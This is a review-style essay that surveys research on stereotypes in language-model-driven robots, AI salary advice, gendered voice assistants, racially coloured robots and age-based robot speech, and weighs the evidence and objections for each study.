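### Robots driven by language models

Azeem and colleagues moved on to robots that use a language model to plan. In a common method, the designer lists the actions available to the robot, and the model estimates how likely each one is as a continuation of a written prompt. The robot takes the likeliest:

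$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L} \; p(l \mid i)$$

where $i$ is the prompt and $L$ the list of actions. The prompt might describe a security robot that rates people as low, medium or high risk, and then mention a Japanese person or a Muslim. Azeem and colleagues varied the description of the person and compared the probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now long outdated.

Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 0.7 that a Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern person was a high security risk, and rated Japanese, British and European people among the least risky. When asked which facial expression a robot should show, it chose disgust for Muslims and Jews, fear for Arabs and sadness for old people. GPT-3.5 predicted with a probability of at least 0.8 that a "gypsy" would have a dirty office, but made no such prediction for a Romani person. Both words refer to the same people,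 many of whom consider "gypsy" a slur, so the difference must come from how writers use the two words. But both models also tended to give a low rescue priority to White and able-bodied people, whom disasters usually put at less risk than others.

These tests may overstate what a deployed robot would do. The prompts named a person's religion or disability even when it had nothing to do with the task, and the model had to choose from a short list with no "can't tell" option. Azeem and colleagues included such details to find out what would happen if designers did the same, and they point out that some published methods do base a robot's behaviour on personal characteristics. Their results are good evidence of the associations inside the two models, but they can't show how often a robot in a hotel or factory would act on those associations.

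Safety training has also changed how models respond to openly stereotyped requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training models to recognize when they should not draw conclusions beyond what an image shows. The models then rejected 96% of "bias-inducing pointing queries", up from 20% before the training. A request to point at the criminal in a row of faces would presumably be one of these. This is close to the behaviour Hundt and colleagues called for in 2022, when they knew of no method that could produce it. A current robot therefore might not pack the "criminal" block as readily as the old one did.

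A high refusal rate protects only against requests that are improper in themselves. A robot asked to help the guests in a lobby has no reason to refuse, but it could still serve men first. Tests of physical safety would not reveal this. The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, checks whether models foresee injuries and respect limits such as the weight a robot can lift. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which many new robots rely on, for bias in ordinary scenes, using more than 30 million images and questions that went beyond gender and occupation. The models made assumptions about people's traits and abilities from their visible identity.

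### Advice on pay and careers

Advice is a good place to look for the remaining bias, because asking for advice is legitimate and each answer may look sensible by itself. Researchers can see the bias only by comparing the answers that otherwise identical people receive.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) made this comparison in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, using 86,000 requests for help in negotiating a job offer. In their first study, a man or woman aged 35 or 45 asked an open question about a job in marketing, computing or consulting. Men received salary targets that were $2,408 higher on average than those for women with the same qualifications. The advice also differed in topic, with 80% of mentions of childcare support appearing in advice to women and 89% of mentions of client engagement appearing in advice to men.

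The second study indicated gender through first names and matching pronouns instead of stating it explicitly. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four recommended higher salaries to men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Each model also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

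| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Of the 25 terms, only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.71). The models had picked up a recognizable norm about who should earn and who should look after the children, although the prompts did not mention a family.

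Other researchers have found similar gaps by race. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), models suggested lower salaries for women, people of colour and people of Hispanic origin. More than 27% of the compared pairs of groups differed significantly, when chance alone would produce about 5% at the conventional threshold. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users than for White users with the same qualifications.

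The differences don't always favour the dominant group, and a single score for "bias" would hide them. In the same work, Llama 3 was more likely to give advantageous legal information to women and nonbinary people than to men. It also advised Black users more often than White users to seek medical attention, which could protect them or lead them to spend time and money needlessly.

The objection about forced choices is weaker here than it was for the security robot. Ranking a fixed list is artificial, but the same pattern appeared in the first study, where the models could recommend anything. However, Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models very little information about each candidate. The gap might shrink when a real user describes her plans and priorities, which are better grounds for advice than her name.

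A harder objection is that the models may be predicting what people want. If women on average care more about flexible hours, advice that reflects this could be useful to many of them, and the model would have estimated $g$ in the earlier equation correctly. Born and colleagues answer that it is still discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes. They add that preferences depend on circumstances, and cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

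This answer is convincing for salary targets, since a preference for flexible hours is no reason to ask for less money before any trade-off has come up. It is less convincing for the order of topics. An adviser who knows nothing about a client has to choose a first topic, and parental leave is reasonable to raise with anyone, but it is unfair to raise it mainly with women and to raise equity mainly with men.

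Born and colleagues measured the advice but not what users did with it, and they could not tell which stage of development produced the difference. It might come from the text developers first trained the models on, from later training on human ratings, or from the instructions that companies add. The source affects the remedy, because better ratings would not remove an association learned from text unless the raters noticed it. They may well miss it. A woman who receives sensible advice about flexible hours cannot tell that a man with the same CV would have been told about stock options, and a rater who sees one answer at a time has the same problem.

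## Are robots and assistants built to fit gender roles, and do people prefer them that way?

Unlike biased career advice, a machine's gender is usually easy to notice. People can hear that a voice assistant sounds like a woman, or see that a robot guard has a man's broad shoulders. Machines have no sex, so a machine's gender consists of the cues its designers choose and the conclusions people draw from them. A company that gives its robot guard a man's body and its assistant a woman's voice reproduces a stereotype about who does which job, even if both machines treat all their users alike.

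### How a machine gets a gender

*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2023) reviewed 35 papers in which researchers gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders and compared people's reactions. Voice was the most common cue, used in 28 studies. People tend to hear a voice with a fundamental frequency of about 110 hertz as male and one of about 210 hertz as female. Sixteen studies used names, such as James and Mary, and six changed the face. A few used hair, body shape or clothes, including a man's hat for a male robot and pink earmuffs for a female one.

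Small cues are enough for people to see a robot as male or female. One team called its robot Taylor in both versions and changed little more than the pronoun. Another found that people saw a gender in the bare head of the robot Furhat, with no face projected onto it. Grassini and Guidi (2026) point out that people may also take a robot without gendered features for male or female because of the work it does.

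Designers don't always choose the cues deliberately. Many of the researchers used the voices that came with commercial software. The standard female faces for Furhat and a similar robot, Socibot, had thinner eyebrows, rosier cheeks and redder lips than the male ones, so anyone who selected "female" also got conventionally feminine features. Marketing can also affect which gender people perceive. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, give the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with an ambiguous design that is marketed differently in different countries. People may see it as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West.

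When designers choose a robot's gender deliberately, they often match it to the job. They expect users to find feminine robots more emotionally intelligent and masculine ones more reliable and competent. They also expect users to deal more easily with a machine that behaves like a familiar kind of person.

### The female voice assistant

UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, criticized this practice in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report with the EQUALS coalition. The title is the reply that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, used to give when a user called it a "bitch". By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which UNESCO considered just as submissive.

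Like Siri, most leading assistants were "exclusively female or female by default" in both name and voice, according to a UNESCO passage in Silicon UK's *Digital Assistants Enforce Gender Bias*. World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019) adds that companies gave them servile personalities. UNESCO objected that assistants obey users however rudely they speak, and that in many communities this reinforces the belief that women will tolerate poor treatment. UNESCO was also concerned about the scale of the problem. Companies sold about 100 million smart speakers in 2018, and by conservative estimates 5% of people's interactions with assistants were sexually explicit, according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*.

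UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports UNESCO's explanation that hardly any women worked on the teams that developed the assistants. Women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers, according to SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*. These figures are compatible with UNESCO's explanation, but they don't rule out a commercial one. A company with many women on its staff might still choose a female voice if it believed customers wanted one.

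Anyone could check UNESCO's description of the assistants by using them, but its claim that they reinforce sexism is harder to establish because that requires evidence about the users.

UNESCO urged companies to stop making assistants female by default. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and asked new users to choose one. But letting users choose a voice does not remove gender from the product, and some newer products are built around gender, such as companion apps whose chatbots can play the user's girlfriend or husband. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, gave such roles to Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older families of language models, and tested which words the models associated with each other. In the largest Llama 3 model, female roles produced the most biased associations about abuse but the least biased about submissiveness.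 A gendered role can therefore change what a model writes as well as how it sounds, though not always towards the stereotype.

### Experiments on matching

*(S)he's got the look* (Eyssel and Hegel, 2012) tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to a robot because of its face and hair. Sixty people looked at pictures of Flobi, a robot with interchangeable hair and lips. They rated the short-haired "male" version as more agentic and the long-haired "female" version as more communal, just as people often rate men and women. They also thought the male version was better suited to stereotypically male tasks and the female version to stereotypically female ones.

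Participants had little information besides a picture, so the experiment shows how readily people extend a stereotype to a machine, but not how they would judge a robot after watching it work. Jasmin Bernotat and colleagues later ran two similar experiments, in which they changed only the waist and shoulders in a drawing of a robot. People again found the female version more suitable for stereotypically female tasks. Participants also placed more cognitive trust in it (trust in a robot's ability rather than its goodwill), which surprised the researchers.

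In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Park, Tay and Jung (2014) introduced 164 participants to a physical robot called "John" or "Joan", with an introverted or extroverted personality. The robot either took their temperature in a healthcare role or asked for their help with an intruder in a security role. Participants had warmer feelings towards the female healthcare robot and the male security robot. They also preferred an extrovert for healthcare and an introvert for security. The robot's gender alone did not affect how much they trusted or accepted it. According to Motherboard's *We're Sexist Toward Robots*, the researchers had expected men to hold more rigid stereotypes than women, but found no strong difference.

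In *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), De'Aira Bryant and colleagues at Georgia Tech showed 150 people videos of the robot Pepper with a male, female or neutral identity. The robot's gender did not affect how competent people thought it would be in various occupations, or how much they trusted that competence.

*People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks* (Neuteboom and de Graaf, 2021) came to a similar conclusion with 89 participants. They saw a picture of the robot Pepper either as "Alexander", with a blue tie, or as "Alexandra", with a pink scarf. The robot's job in a hospital was either to analyse medical data or to give patients emotional support. Participants considered the robot more competent at analysis than at emotional support, by 0.58 standard deviations, and trusted its abilities more, by 0.47. Neither the robot's gender nor a match between gender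 and task significantly affected either judgment.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people didn't see "Alexander" as male. In a pretest, they rated "Alexander" 5.56 and "Alexandra" 7.67 on a scale from 1 (mostly male) to 9 (mostly female). Neuteboom and de Graaf had in effect compared a slightly feminine robot with a very feminine one. Of the 191 papers that Seaborn and colleagues assessed in detail, 54 manipulated a machine's gender without measuring whether people perceived it, so they could have the same problem undetected.

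### Looks and personality together

Grassini and Guidi avoided this problem by testing their pictures first. They used an image generator to create pictures of two robots, one with broad shoulders and one with pink accents. People in the pretest rated the first robot 6.7 and the second 1.4 on a seven-point scale of masculinity, but judged the two about equally old and human-like.

The researchers recruited 329 people online and analysed the answers of the 314 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw one of the two robots. One group read that the robot was decisive, self-confident and never gave up, another read that it was warm, gentle and helpful, and a third read nothing about its personality. Participants then rated the robot's suitability for five stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike, performing surgery and guarding a home, and five stereotypically feminine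 ones, such as caring for a child, preparing meals and providing therapy.

For the masculine tasks, the masculine-looking robot scored 4.78 out of 7 and the feminine-looking one 4.29. For the feminine tasks, both scored 4.06. Robots described as decisive also seemed more suitable for masculine tasks than those described as gentle (4.76 against 4.33), but a gentle personality gave no significant advantage for feminine tasks. The feminine-looking robot was thus at a disadvantage for masculine tasks but had no advantage in childcare, where it should have had one if people applied the same stereotypes to robots as to job candidates.

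Grassini and Guidi suggest that people may think of robots as male by default. They also cite earlier research in which feminine robots seemed better suited to feminine tasks only if they looked very human, which their two robots did not. Another possible explanation is that repairing a bike is mechanical, while therapy depends on a relationship that participants may have doubted any robot could provide.

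The robot's appearance and personality did not affect how much people trusted it or how willing they were to accept its help, whether or not the two matched. The robot did seem more human when they matched. The table gives the average human-likeness ratings.

| Robot's appearance | Gentle personality | Decisive personality | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 2.48 | 2.14 | 2.10 |
| Masculine | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.34 |

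The differences are small, and even the matched robots didn't seem very human. The pictures also differed in colour, posture and facial expression, so gender may not be the only cause. But the pattern fits the idea that people expect a certain character from a masculine or feminine body, and find a robot less lifelike when its character doesn't match its body.

### The overall pattern

The studies in Perugia and Lisy's review involved 3,902 participants and measured 132 outcomes. The robot's gender by itself had a statistically significant effect on only 22 of these. It had no significant effect on any of the 10 measures of competence, 15 of likeability or 8 of acceptance. Most of the significant effects involved stereotypes, such as which traits people attributed to the robot and which tasks they thought suited it, and they came mainly from experiments with pictures.

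Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Thirteen of the studies also never checked whether participants perceived the intended gender. Still, a large and general preference for matched robots should have shown up somewhere in those 33 measures. People also didn't consistently prefer robots of their own gender. The participant's gender mattered for 16 outcomes, and participants favoured a robot of their own gender on eight of them and one of the opposite gender on the rest.

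People's reactions to a robot's behaviour may be more informative than how much they like it in general. Jackson and colleagues showed 118 people a video of a robot supervising a game of Battleship. When one player left the room, the other made a morally dubious request, which the robot refused. Men liked male robots that refused forcefully, but not female ones. In another experiment, children found a female robot's appearance less likeable when it showed strong anger, but found a male robot more likeable when it did. These reactions resemble the penalties that prescriptive stereotypes impose on assertive women. They also lend some support to Coggins and Steinert's guess that staff would complain about a robot that gave orders in a feminine voice.

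Service work may be an exception to the weak effect on acceptance. In one of the five papers from 2021 and 2022 that Perugia and Lisy added, customers were more satisfied with a female service robot than with a male one. In another, people were more willing to use a cooperative female robot than a competitive male one. But in that second study, robots whose gender matched their personality did no better overall than mismatched ones, so customers may have wanted a feminine, cooperative helper rather than a match. Perugia and Lisy suspect that people find female robots suitable for service because they are used to seeing women in such jobs.

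### Should designers give people what they expect?

The commercial argument for matching a robot's gender to its job is that familiar designs are easier to use. Someone who sees a robot that looks like a typical nurse or guard can guess what it does and how to approach it. Some researchers think people like matched robots more because of what psychologists call perceptual fluency, the ease with which people take in something that fits their expectations. Neuteboom and de Graaf call matching gender to task the easiest way to deal with users' stereotypes, but add that robots could challenge those stereotypes instead.

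The evidence gives this argument only limited support. Grassini and Guidi note that their results don't fit the fluency explanation, since people didn't trust or like matched robots more than mismatched ones. A hotel may have some reason to expect happier guests with a female receptionist robot, but a hospital has much less reason to care about the gender of a robot that analyses medical data.

Perugia and Lisy reply on ethical grounds that designers don't have to satisfy a preference that comes from a discriminatory view of women's place in society. The roboticist Ayanna Howard made a similar point on Science Friday, saying that if she made a surgical robot male because she assumed surgeons are men, she would only be reinforcing the stereotype. Howard would leave the choice of gender to users, who may well assign one anyway.

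The unjust origin of a preference doesn't settle whether satisfying it is wrong. An employer who hired only women as receptionists because guests liked it would shut men out of those jobs and steer women into them, but a hotel that gives a robot a woman's voice does neither. To object to the voice on ethical grounds, one would have to show that it harms people in some other way, for instance that guests who give orders to a feminine robot all day come to expect more deference from women.

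None of these preference experiments tested for such a harm. They measured the stereotypes people applied to a robot, and people could have applied those stereotypes just as strongly even if robots had no influence on people. Perugia and Lisy call for studies of whether stereotyping robots affects people's attitudes towards other people.

Designers have to decide whether to match a machine's gender to its role before the evidence on harm is complete. Matching seems to bring little gain in trust or acceptance outside service work, so even a modest risk of harm could be reason enough to avoid it. If the benefits were large, a company would need good evidence of harm to give them up.

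## Do robots carry racial expectations about who does which work?

People may attribute a race to a robot as well as a gender. Stereotypes in the United States link Latinos with manual labour, Asian people with academic ability, Black people with athletic ability and White people with the professions. If people extend these stereotypes to robots, buyers could end up with pale robots for healthcare and dark ones for construction.

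### How people see a race in a robot

In *Robotics has a race problem*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) argues that a robot can have a race in much the same sense as a person. He treats race as a matter of how people classify and treat one another, not as a biological fact. On this view, if most people who meet a robot respond to it as White, it is White, whatever its designers intended. Surface colour is the most obvious cue, but Sparrow also mentions facial features, accent and occupation. Where most cleaners belong to one racial group, people might assign a cleaning robot to that group because of its work.

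A robot's name may be enough to trigger ethnic expectations about its abilities. In Bartneck's podcast episode *Robots and Racism* (2019), the psychologist Friederike Eyssel describes showing German participants the same picture of a robot. Some learned that it had a German name and came from Germany, others that it had a Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. Participants rated the "German" robot as more capable and better designed. They may have been judging Turkish engineering rather than the robot's ethnicity, since the place of manufacture changed along with the name.

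In a second experiment, Eyssel's team varied the robot's appearance instead. On average, White Americans credited a darker robot with as much of a mind as a lighter one. But participants with strong prejudice against African Americans rated the darker robot differently from those with little prejudice, so a group average can hide a bias that only some people have.

### White plastic

Sparrow counted the colours of 125 humanoid robots in a database of machines from laboratories around the world. Eighty-two were entirely or almost entirely white, and another eight were mostly white. Sixteen were silver, fourteen were brightly coloured, two were grey and only three were black or brown. Sparrow argues that White is the default race for robots, because designers who want a different one have to signal it deliberately. Examples include Bina48, a talking head modelled on a particular African American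 woman, and Ibn Sina, a robot from the United Arab Emirates with olive skin, a beard and a turban. An earlier example is the "Rastus" robot, a racist caricature of a Black servant that the American company Westinghouse built in 1930.

According to The Conversation's *Why are so many robots white*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal note in *The Whiteness of AI* how many stock images show robots with reflective white surfaces.

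The Conversation also gives a more ordinary explanation, which doesn't require anyone to think about race. Most laboratories buy robots rather than build them, so their robots reflect the design choices of a few manufacturers, such as Aldebaran, which designed Pepper. Those manufacturers tend to favour a clean, clinical look in shiny white plastic, like that of the original iPod.

Sparrow replies that people can see a race in a robot even if its designer never thought of one. He adds that the gleaming white future of science fiction was largely a future without people of colour, so the fashion has a racial history. The first reply is correct, but it makes his claim depend on what people see in white plastic. The experiments he cites don't settle this. The best known used robots in the colours of human skin, and Sparrow relies on cultural history for his view that glossy white suggests Whiteness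 even more strongly.

### The shooter-bias experiments

That experiment was adapted from a test that the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues published in 2002. New York police had killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man, after mistaking his wallet for a gun, and Correll wanted to know whether race affects such mistakes. Participants see a man holding a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can, and have less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They tend to be quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to spare unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. Black participants in the original research showed the same tendency, which suggests that it comes from awareness of a stereotype and not only hostility.

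In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) showed participants pictures of people and of Nao, a small humanoid robot, coloured to match the skin of a Black or a White person. Participants showed racial bias towards the robots as well as the people, and largely agreed on each robot's race.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that participants in the earlier study had answered questions about Black and White Americans before the test, which could have primed them by bringing racial stereotypes to mind. Ogunyale and colleagues showed 198 people videos of a black or a white toy-sized robot making happy or angry gestures, without mentioning stereotypes. Participants recognized anger in 64% of the black robot's angry gestures and 59% of the white robot's, and how intense they found the emotions did not differ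 significantly between the robots. But recognizing a gesture at leisure is very different from deciding in a split second whether to shoot, so this null result doesn't show that priming caused the earlier result.

Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019) answered the objection more directly in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*. They repeated the test with 106 people, removed the human pictures and asked about race only afterwards. Part of the bias remained. Participants took more than 600 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed robot, and 5 to 8 milliseconds longer if it was dark than if it was light. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and made no more mistakes with one colour than with the other.

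In a second experiment, with 312 people, Addison and colleagues added brown robots and two other robot models, and the bias was no longer statistically significant. In Bartneck's podcast, the psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran suggests that a third colour may have made the racial groups less relevant, or that brown robots brought to mind several groups with conflicting stereotypes. The experiment may also have missed a bias because each participant responded to only 20 pictures of each colour, compared with 64 in the first experiment, which makes a difference of a few milliseconds much harder to detect. For one of the three models, participants were still slower to spare the dark version.

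### A robot for each job

The shooter test measures an association with danger. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) tested associations with occupations by asking people to choose robots for particular jobs. Its first study had 421 American participants, about a quarter each Asian, Black, Latino and White. Everyone saw pictures of a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field, all in muted colours and without people. For each scene, they chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of faces, and the others were silver and teal. Each participant saw robots at one of five levels of human-likeness, from a limbless machine to a full human outline.

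The table shows how often participants chose each colour.

| Robot colour | Construction | Hospital | Tutoring | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8.8% | 27.9% | 23.5% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 7.8% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| Brown | 11.9% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Dark | 19.0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Silver | 23.0% | 21.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Teal | 29.5% | 23.6% | 30.6% | 24.2% |

People chose silver or teal robots about half the time, but the light robot was the most popular single option for the hospital. Compared with the construction site, the odds of choosing a light robot were 4.43 times as high for the hospital and 4.99 times as high for tutoring. The odds of choosing a dark robot were 0.12 times as high for the hospital and 0.26 times as high for tutoring. Sports did not differ significantly from construction.

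Participants did not simply choose robots that looked like themselves. White participants chose the light hospital robot least often (17.1%) and Asian participants most often (37.9%). Black participants were the most likely to choose a dark robot for construction (31.8%), followed by White participants (26.7%).

These preferences may be about race or only about colour. In a companion paper, *Why That Robot?* (2026), the same researchers analysed 4,146 written reasons from this study and a second one. About 52% were practical, such as that a light robot looked cleaner in a hospital or that a dark one would show less dirt on a building site. Only 48 answers, or 1.2%, referred to identity or to who usually does the job, such as "because most athletes... are black". The researchers suspect that many of the practical reasons are rationalizations of a racial preference, but acknowledge that they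 inferred this from the choices and did not measure motives.

Some of the results favour the innocent explanation. He and colleagues had expected the job to matter more when the robots looked more human, as it should if people saw them as members of a race, but their statistical model did not support this. But dirt and hygiene don't explain why people wanted light-coloured tutors. Participants often said that they wanted a tutor to seem approachable, which could reflect a general liking for pale colours or a stereotype about pale people. Researchers could compare these choices with the colours people choose for hospital trolleys and wheelbarrows, which nobody sees as having a race.

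### What the pictures of professionals changed

In the second study, 617 other participants saw the same scenes with a human professional in them. In the stereotypical versions, the construction worker was Latino, the hospital professional White, the tutor Asian and the sports professional Black. In the other versions, the construction worker was White, the hospital professional Latino, the tutor Black and the sports professional Asian. Each participant saw two stereotypical scenes and two non-stereotypical ones. He and colleagues checked whether participants chose the robot whose skin tone matched the professional's.

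The odds of choosing the matching robot were 5.93 times as high after a stereotypical picture as after an untypical one. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* misreports this as a comparison with the first study's participants, who had seen no professionals. The odds ratio also exaggerates the difference in how often people chose the matching robot. According to the companion paper, they did so 19.2% of the time after stereotypical pictures and 6.9% after untypical ones.

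Most of that gap was present even without the pictures. The colours that matched the stereotypical pictures were brown for construction, light for the hospital, medium for tutoring and dark for sports. Participants in the first study, who saw no professionals, chose these colours about 17% of the time on average, and the colours that matched the untypical pictures about 8% of the time. The pictures therefore seem to have raised stereotypical matches by about two percentage points and lowered the others by about one. These are averages across different groups of participants, and He and colleagues report stronger shifts for tutoring and sports. But the evidence that briefly seeing a professional changes people's choice of robot is much weaker than the ratio of 5.93 suggests.

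### From robot choices to human jobs

A buyer who followed these preferences and chose only among the four skin tones could reproduce a racial division of labour in machines, with light robots in hospitals and homes and dark ones on construction sites and sports fields. If the buyer could also choose silver or teal and took the most popular colour for each job, no job would get a dark robot. Hospitals would get light robots, construction sites and tutoring services teal ones, and sports fields silver ones.

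He and colleagues warn that such a workforce could reinforce stereotypes about people and affect their career aspirations, but they measured choices of robots, not beliefs about human workers. One possible mechanism comes from social role theory, which holds that people form stereotypes by observing which groups do which jobs. If people also count robots as examples, a hospital full of pale robots could strengthen people's association of light skin with medicine. Yogeeswaran expects something like this to happen if robots that look like one group do the cleaning while those that look like another get the better roles. Hardly anyone has tested whether people generalize from robots in this way.

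Robots might not carry racial expectations if people think of them as a separate kind of thing. *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) found that a humanoid robot's skin tone and its male or female traits had little influence on how people stereotyped it. According to Scientific American, participants seemed to apply stereotypes about robots instead. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who watches people interact with real robots in Europe and Asia, told the magazine that race had not emerged as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He also doubts that findings from American participants apply elsewhere.

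People sometimes react with more hostility outside the laboratory. In Bartneck's podcast, the researcher Megan Strait describes comparing YouTube comments on three very lifelike female robots. Commenters wrote more sexual, violent or stereotyped remarks about Bina48 and Yangyang, which look Black and Asian respectively, than about Nadine, which Strait's team classed as White. The three robots differ in many ways besides race, but the comments came from ordinary viewers who hadn't been asked about race. The comments show hostility towards the robots, but they don't show that the robots made anyone more hostile to people.

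### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow thinks that if people see race in robots, designers of humanoid robots face a dilemma. Robots that all look White leave other people out, as an all-White television cast does, and this may express or encourage racism. They may also work less well where race affects trust. Sparrow gives the example of a White-looking police robot, which residents of a Black neighbourhood might regard as a provocation.

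Remedying this by also building robots that look Black, Brown or Asian raises another problem, because most robots exist to take orders and the word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. Sparrow argues that a Black-looking servant robot would therefore represent a Black slave and recall the history of slavery. Mixing the colours within every job would prevent the pattern of White teachers and Black shoeshiners that he warns against, but the Black-looking robots would still be servants. He raises the possibility that such machines would make people more inclined to treat one another as slaves, but doesn't argue for it at length. The representation might be disrespectful even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

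Sparrow's solution is to build robots to which people don't attribute a race, either by using colours such as blue and green or by abandoning the human shape. Abandoning the human shape has drawbacks, because a humanoid robot fits into rooms designed for people and can communicate through gestures. Changing the colour looks easier, given how many of He and colleagues' participants chose silver or teal when they could. Some explained that a robot should be neutral or have no race, and the share of answers giving this reason rose from 2.5% to 10.6% as the robots became more human-like.

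Changing a robot's colour may not stop people from assigning it a race if its face, voice or job still suggests one. Sparrow worries that people may see any non-white humanoid in a service role as Black or Brown, because of the old association between robots and slaves. Experts have also disagreed about Tesla's Optimus, which has a mostly white body and a black head. One critic of its 2021 presentation saw blackface and the fantasy of an obedient Black servant, while Sparrow told Scientific American that he reads the design as white. A manufacturer that wants a robot without a race would have to ask a varied group of people what they see, preferably while the robot is doing its job.

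## How do machines carry expectations about age?

Designers can make a robot seem young or old, but expectations about age matter most when a machine assesses people. A receptionist robot might speak more slowly to anyone with white hair, and a hiring tool might estimate an applicant's energy from their graduation date.

Psychologists distinguish two forms of ageism. Hostile ageism is the view that older people are burdens who should leave jobs and resources to the young. Benevolent ageism is the view that they are warm but incapable, which leads others to help them unasked or make decisions for them. A care robot would act on the benevolent form if it buttoned a cardigan for a man who can do it himself. It would enforce an idea of how older people should behave if an 80-year-old asked about nightclubs and it listed matinees instead. Young people face expectations too, such as the belief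 that a 25-year-old worker lacks the authority to lead.

### How designers picture older users

Papers on social robots for elder care have commonly portrayed older people as frail, lonely, bad with technology and expensive to look after. Even papers that describe active older people tend to present the robot as their rescue from dependence. Engineers have proposed talking robots for health questionnaires, for example, on the grounds that elderly patients often can't manage a tablet. Many researchers ask how to make older people accept a robot, but not whether they want one. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology designers more generally have often treated ageing as a problem for technology to solve.

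These assumptions can determine what a robot is able to do. Designers who expect frailty will build in pill reminders and fall alarms, and may not think of an older person who wants help running a business. A robot for people with dementia has to cope with dementia, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone over 65 needs as much care as those who need the most.

Some researchers have looked beyond that group. Deutsch, Erel and colleagues showed videos of six home robots to 30 older adults without cognitive impairment and interviewed them about their reactions, to find out what healthy older people need. *Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025), a paper on robots that researchers design with older adults, calls for more attention to how ageism and power relations influence technology.

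### Elderspeak

Elderspeak is a simplified way of talking to older adults that resembles baby talk. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) lists its typical features: slow speech, a high pitch, exaggerated intonation, short sentences, pet names such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". A caregiver might say, "we're going to put our sweater on now". García cites research that found elderspeak in almost a quarter of utterances to older people and in two-thirds of nursing-home conversations.

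*Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and concluded that the main cause of elderspeak is ageism. Younger caregivers notice signs of old age or impairment and simplify their speech. The habit is often well meant, but *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* reports that it can lower people's self-esteem and make them feel patronized. García cites a finding that elderspeak doubled the likelihood that people with dementia would resist care.

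Parts of elderspeak do help, however. Shorter, simpler sentences make instructions easier to follow, and slower speech can improve comprehension. García argues that speech becomes patronizing mainly when features are combined, and that exaggerated intonation contributes much of the effect. Healthy older people know more words than younger adults but take longer to process them, so they may benefit from a slower pace but not from a simpler vocabulary. A robot with a single "elderly mode" that changed both would simplify its vocabulary unnecessarily for them, though someone with dementia may need both changes.

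*Hospitable Travel Agent Dialogue Robot* (Tsubokura, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an android travel agent, built for a Japanese competition, that adapted its speech to a person's age. It spoke fairly informally to teenagers, a little more politely to people in their twenties and thirties, and most politely to anyone 40 or over. For people over 60, it also spoke more slowly and at a lower pitch to make its synthetic voice easier to understand.

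Tsubokura and colleagues' android would speak more slowly to a 61-year-old with perfect hearing but not to a 35-year-old who is hard of hearing. This differs from elderspeak, which raises the pitch and drops the formality. Users ranked the android third of 13 robots for likeability. The researchers attribute this partly to its age rules, though they had no version without the rules to compare it with.

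Age is also a poor guide to the manners people prefer. In *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023), older adults preferred a voice assistant with an informal style, which helped them relate it to friends and family. Their reactions also depended on personality, especially agreeableness. The Japanese designers had assumed that older customers prefer formality, which may be correct in Japan, where salespeople use honorific language.

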